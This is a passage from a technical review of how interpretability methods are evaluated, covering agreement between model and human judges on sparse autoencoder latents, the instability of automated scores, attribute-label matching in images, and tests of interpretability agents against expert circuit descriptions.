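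Both figures can be true because the scores hardly varied. A match rate of 97.3% leaves about 12 disagreements across the 30 latents. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no prediction, exactly one of them is right, so each disagreement shifts their scores for that latent relative to each other by one text in 15, or 6.7 points. That shift would be small if scores ranged from 20% to 100%, but the two kinds of autoencoder in this check averaged about 92% in the main evaluation, so most latents probably scored near the top of the scale.

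The effect is easy to calculate if both sets of scores have the same average and the same standard deviation, σ:

r = 1 − σ_D²/(2σ²)

Here σ_D² is the variance of the difference between the two judges' scores. With scores counted in texts, 12 scattered disagreements over 30 latents give a variance of about 0.4. A correlation of 0.74 then corresponds to a σ of 0.88 texts, or about 6 percentage points. If σ had been 20 points, the same 12 disagreements would have given a correlation of 0.98. A wider spread also helps to explain the higher correlation of 0.85 that Paulo and Belrose found for their intruder task, where latents' scores ranged from below 30% to above 80%.

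Which figure matters depends on the use. GPT-5-mini was nearly interchangeable with these annotators for predicting whether a text activates a latent, but only a fair guide for picking out the clearest latents. Comparing methods can be harder still. The new method averaged 92.4% and its baseline 92.1%, a gap of 0.3 points, while the model and the annotators disagreed on 2.7% of predictions. Disagreements that mostly went one way could easily outweigh the gap between methods. Jin and colleagues don't rely on this gap, and conclude only that their method leaves interpretability roughly unchanged.

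### How automated scores depend on the pipeline

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) outlines how automated scoring usually works. One language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, a scorer uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts, and a program combines the results. Every step involves choices unrelated to the latent.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied those choices one at a time for latents from two language models. They measured the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents:

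ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

A value of 1 means that each latent keeps its score whatever the researchers change, and values below 0.5 count as poor. (Estimates can fall slightly below zero.) These are the results for the smaller model, Pythia-160M:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of example texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
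| Collection that the texts came from | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

In simulation, the scorer predicts the latent's activity word by word. In detection, it picks out the texts that activate the latent, and in fuzzing, it checks whether marked words fit the description. Purity measures whether the strongest activations all show the described concept.

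The first row is the most worrying. Drawing a different random set of examples from the same collection should barely affect a latent's score, yet two of the four measures showed almost no stability when the examples changed. For simulation, the choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variance, while the type of sparse autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. Except under fuzzing, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. It is less clearly a fault if scores change with the collection, since a latent may respond to something that occurs in computer code and not in Wikipedia. But scores also changed between two collections of general web text.

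Averages were steadier, with the mean detection score staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections, although the simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. The finding is therefore most serious for anyone who selects individual latents by score. As with the correlation of 0.74, a low ICC can also mean that the latents don't differ much. Van der Ben and colleagues used one scoring model throughout and tested only whether scores are consistent, which is necessary for a valid measure but not sufficient. They recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws and reporting the ICC.

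A consistent score can still reflect the way the test was built. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of latents. Texts that activated a latent had 1.9 marked words on average, and texts that did not had 3.6. A rule that used only the count of marked words, and was set using the number in the inactive texts, reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the descriptions. In a preregistered test on 500 new latents, a similar rule that did not use that number was still more accurate than the language models, at 0.902 compared with 0.844.

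The clue in the Boltz-1 intruder task was the same kind of flaw. The language models were not necessarily counting marks, and when Chen removed the clue, the score of the one model tested hardly changed. Published rankings may therefore be sound, but an accuracy of 0.84 is not evidence for a description if a rule that doesn't use the description scores higher. Chen suggests reporting the best such rule's score beside every result and repeating the test with shuffled descriptions. In one test without these clues, predictions correlated with a latent's activity at 0.33 when the scorer had the right description and at 0.01 when the scorer had a different latent's description.

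### Attributes that people labelled earlier

Klotz and colleagues use labelled photographs instead of judges. Photographs of birds have labels for 312 attributes, such as the colour and pattern of body parts, and photographs of everyday scenes have labels for objects. People supplied the labels, and a program looks for latents that are active on the pictures with a given label.

A single latent may cover only part of an attribute, so the program can combine several:

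1. It treats each latent as simply on or off for each image.
2. It picks the latent that best matches the attribute's labels.
3. It sets aside the labelled images that this latent covers and picks the latent that best matches the rest.
4. It stops when another latent no longer improves the F1-score, or after three latents in the recommended version.

A larger autoencoder is more likely to produce a match by chance, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size from each autoencoder's score before comparing sizes.

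A match may still be a coincidence of the data. If most birds with spotted breasts stand in grass, a latent that responds to grass will match "spotted breast". To test for this, Klotz and colleagues had an image generator edit one attribute and leave the rest alone, for example turning a solid breast into a spotted one. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. The latents matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off:

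score = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Each Δ is the share of image pairs in which the matched latents switch on, minus the share in which they switch off. If the "spotted" latents switch on in 60% of pairs and the "solid" latents switch off in 40%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. The highest possible score is 2. The grass latent would contribute nothing because the grass stays the same.

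This second test proved its worth. With one type of autoencoder on the bird photographs, larger versions matched the labels better and better, up to 2,048 latents, but their response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Both of the new scores also dropped clearly for untrained autoencoders and random numbers, which three existing automatic scores failed to do consistently. One of the three was the score that the researchers behind *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* had compared with the opinions of three annotators. (It rates single latents, and Klotz and colleagues averaged it over a whole autoencoder, a use it wasn't designed for.)

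When no person sees the explanation, the scores measure only how well a latent matches the labels. They can't show whether a heat map or a set of examples would help anyone recognise the attribute. They also miss attributes that the labels leave out. The bird labels describe only birds, so a latent that responds to garden feeders matches none of them, although an annotator would easily name it. Labels may also be too coarse. A latent for thick black frames would match "glasses" poorly, while a person would write "thick black frames".

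The matching score also averages over attributes, so it may leave out most latents. With up to three latents for each of 312 attributes, at most 936 of the 4,096 latents in the largest autoencoder can count. The other 3,160 could be meaningless without lowering the score, whereas an annotator judging a random sample of latents would soon notice that many were meaningless. Klotz and colleagues warn that poor labels make both scores unreliable.

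### Expert descriptions as the answer key

Researchers who build AI systems to explain models often test these systems by checking whether they reach the same conclusions as published work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) did this with six analyses of circuits, the sets of components that carry out a particular task inside a language model. One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Most of the components were attention heads, which move information between words.

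An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 studied each component by running experiments and revising its hypotheses. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to the experts'. The agent did well, though not perfectly, and so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered once. The comparison covered only final answers, so it did not measure how well the agent designed its experiments.

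Some of the disagreements came from faults in the answer key. The experts had labelled one head a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent didn't find this pattern consistently, so Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in 42% of cases. This is far too often to be chance, so the label has some basis, but it describes less than half of the head's behaviour. It may also fit the experts' sentences better than general text.

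The agent may also have known the answers already. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed specific heads and their roles from memory. Its reports had given little sign of this, because it never said it recognised the task, mostly used its own terms and still got some heads wrong. For another circuit, it could guess a plausible mechanism without any evidence.

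To measure the role of memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed shuffled results into the agent's evidence:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy barely changed until α passed 0.7 and then fell substantially. The agent was therefore using the evidence, since noise would not have reduced its accuracy if it had relied on recall alone. Either memory or skill at reading noisy data could explain the stable accuracy at lower values of α.

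They propose a replacement that needs no experts. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. One part of a head determines where it looks (KQ) and another what it passes on (OV). The researchers swap each part separately and measure the change in the model's next-word probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when nothing changes:

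distance = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

The silhouette, a standard score for groupings, runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when heads are close to others in their group and far from the rest. Across five of the tasks, random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. In four tasks, groupings closer to the experts' tended to score higher.

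The experts' groups therefore had some basis in the model's behaviour, even where their descriptions were incomplete. But the metric ignores the descriptions, so an agent that grouped the heads correctly would get the same score even if it described them all wrongly. An agent that had memorised the right groups would score well too. Heads in different layers also receive different inputs, so two of them could perform the same kind of function and still fail the swap. Haklay and colleagues call the metric a proof of concept.

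### Human judgement or model behaviour as the standard

Kenny et al. and Klotz et al. both note that the field regards human evaluation as the gold standard. The argument for it is that explanations are meant for people. A score that nobody has compared with human judgements may measure the number of marked words, or luck in a random draw. Measurements of behaviour also depend on people for their meaning. The bird test works because someone had decided that a spotted breast was worth labelling, and the swap test can show that two heads are alike but not what they do.

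People, including experts, are often wrong about models, which is an argument against relying on human judges. The "previous-token" label was published before a count over 150 texts revealed its limits. Anyone with the model can also measure its behaviour again, whereas repeating a human study requires recruiting new people.

Much of this dispute goes away once the claim is specific. "This head attends to the previous token" is a claim about the model, so the count should overrule the experts. "People can see that this edit changes skin colour" is a claim about people, so if they write "bright" and "light" instead, measuring the classifier can't show that they saw a change in skin colour. Some claims need evidence from both people and the model. When people use an explanation to predict a model's outputs, the model's behaviour determines which predictions are correct. *Understanding AI from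 the Inside* proposes a similar test for repairing a model, which compares the share of errors that people fix with and without an explanation. If a language model replaces the people in either test, the correct answers stay the same, but the test measures the language model's understanding instead of people's.

Even for claims about people, one human study is an imperfect standard. Some of the human rankings in Kenny and colleagues' comparison rest on differences that were not statistically significant, so a model that did not reproduce them may have been closer to what a larger study would find. Before relying on a substitute, researchers should have enough people judge a random sample of the same units, including some to which the substitute gave low scores. They should then check the kind of agreement that the claim requires. Matching predictions are enough for claims about single texts,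 but to claim that one method beats another, people and the substitute must agree on the difference between the methods.
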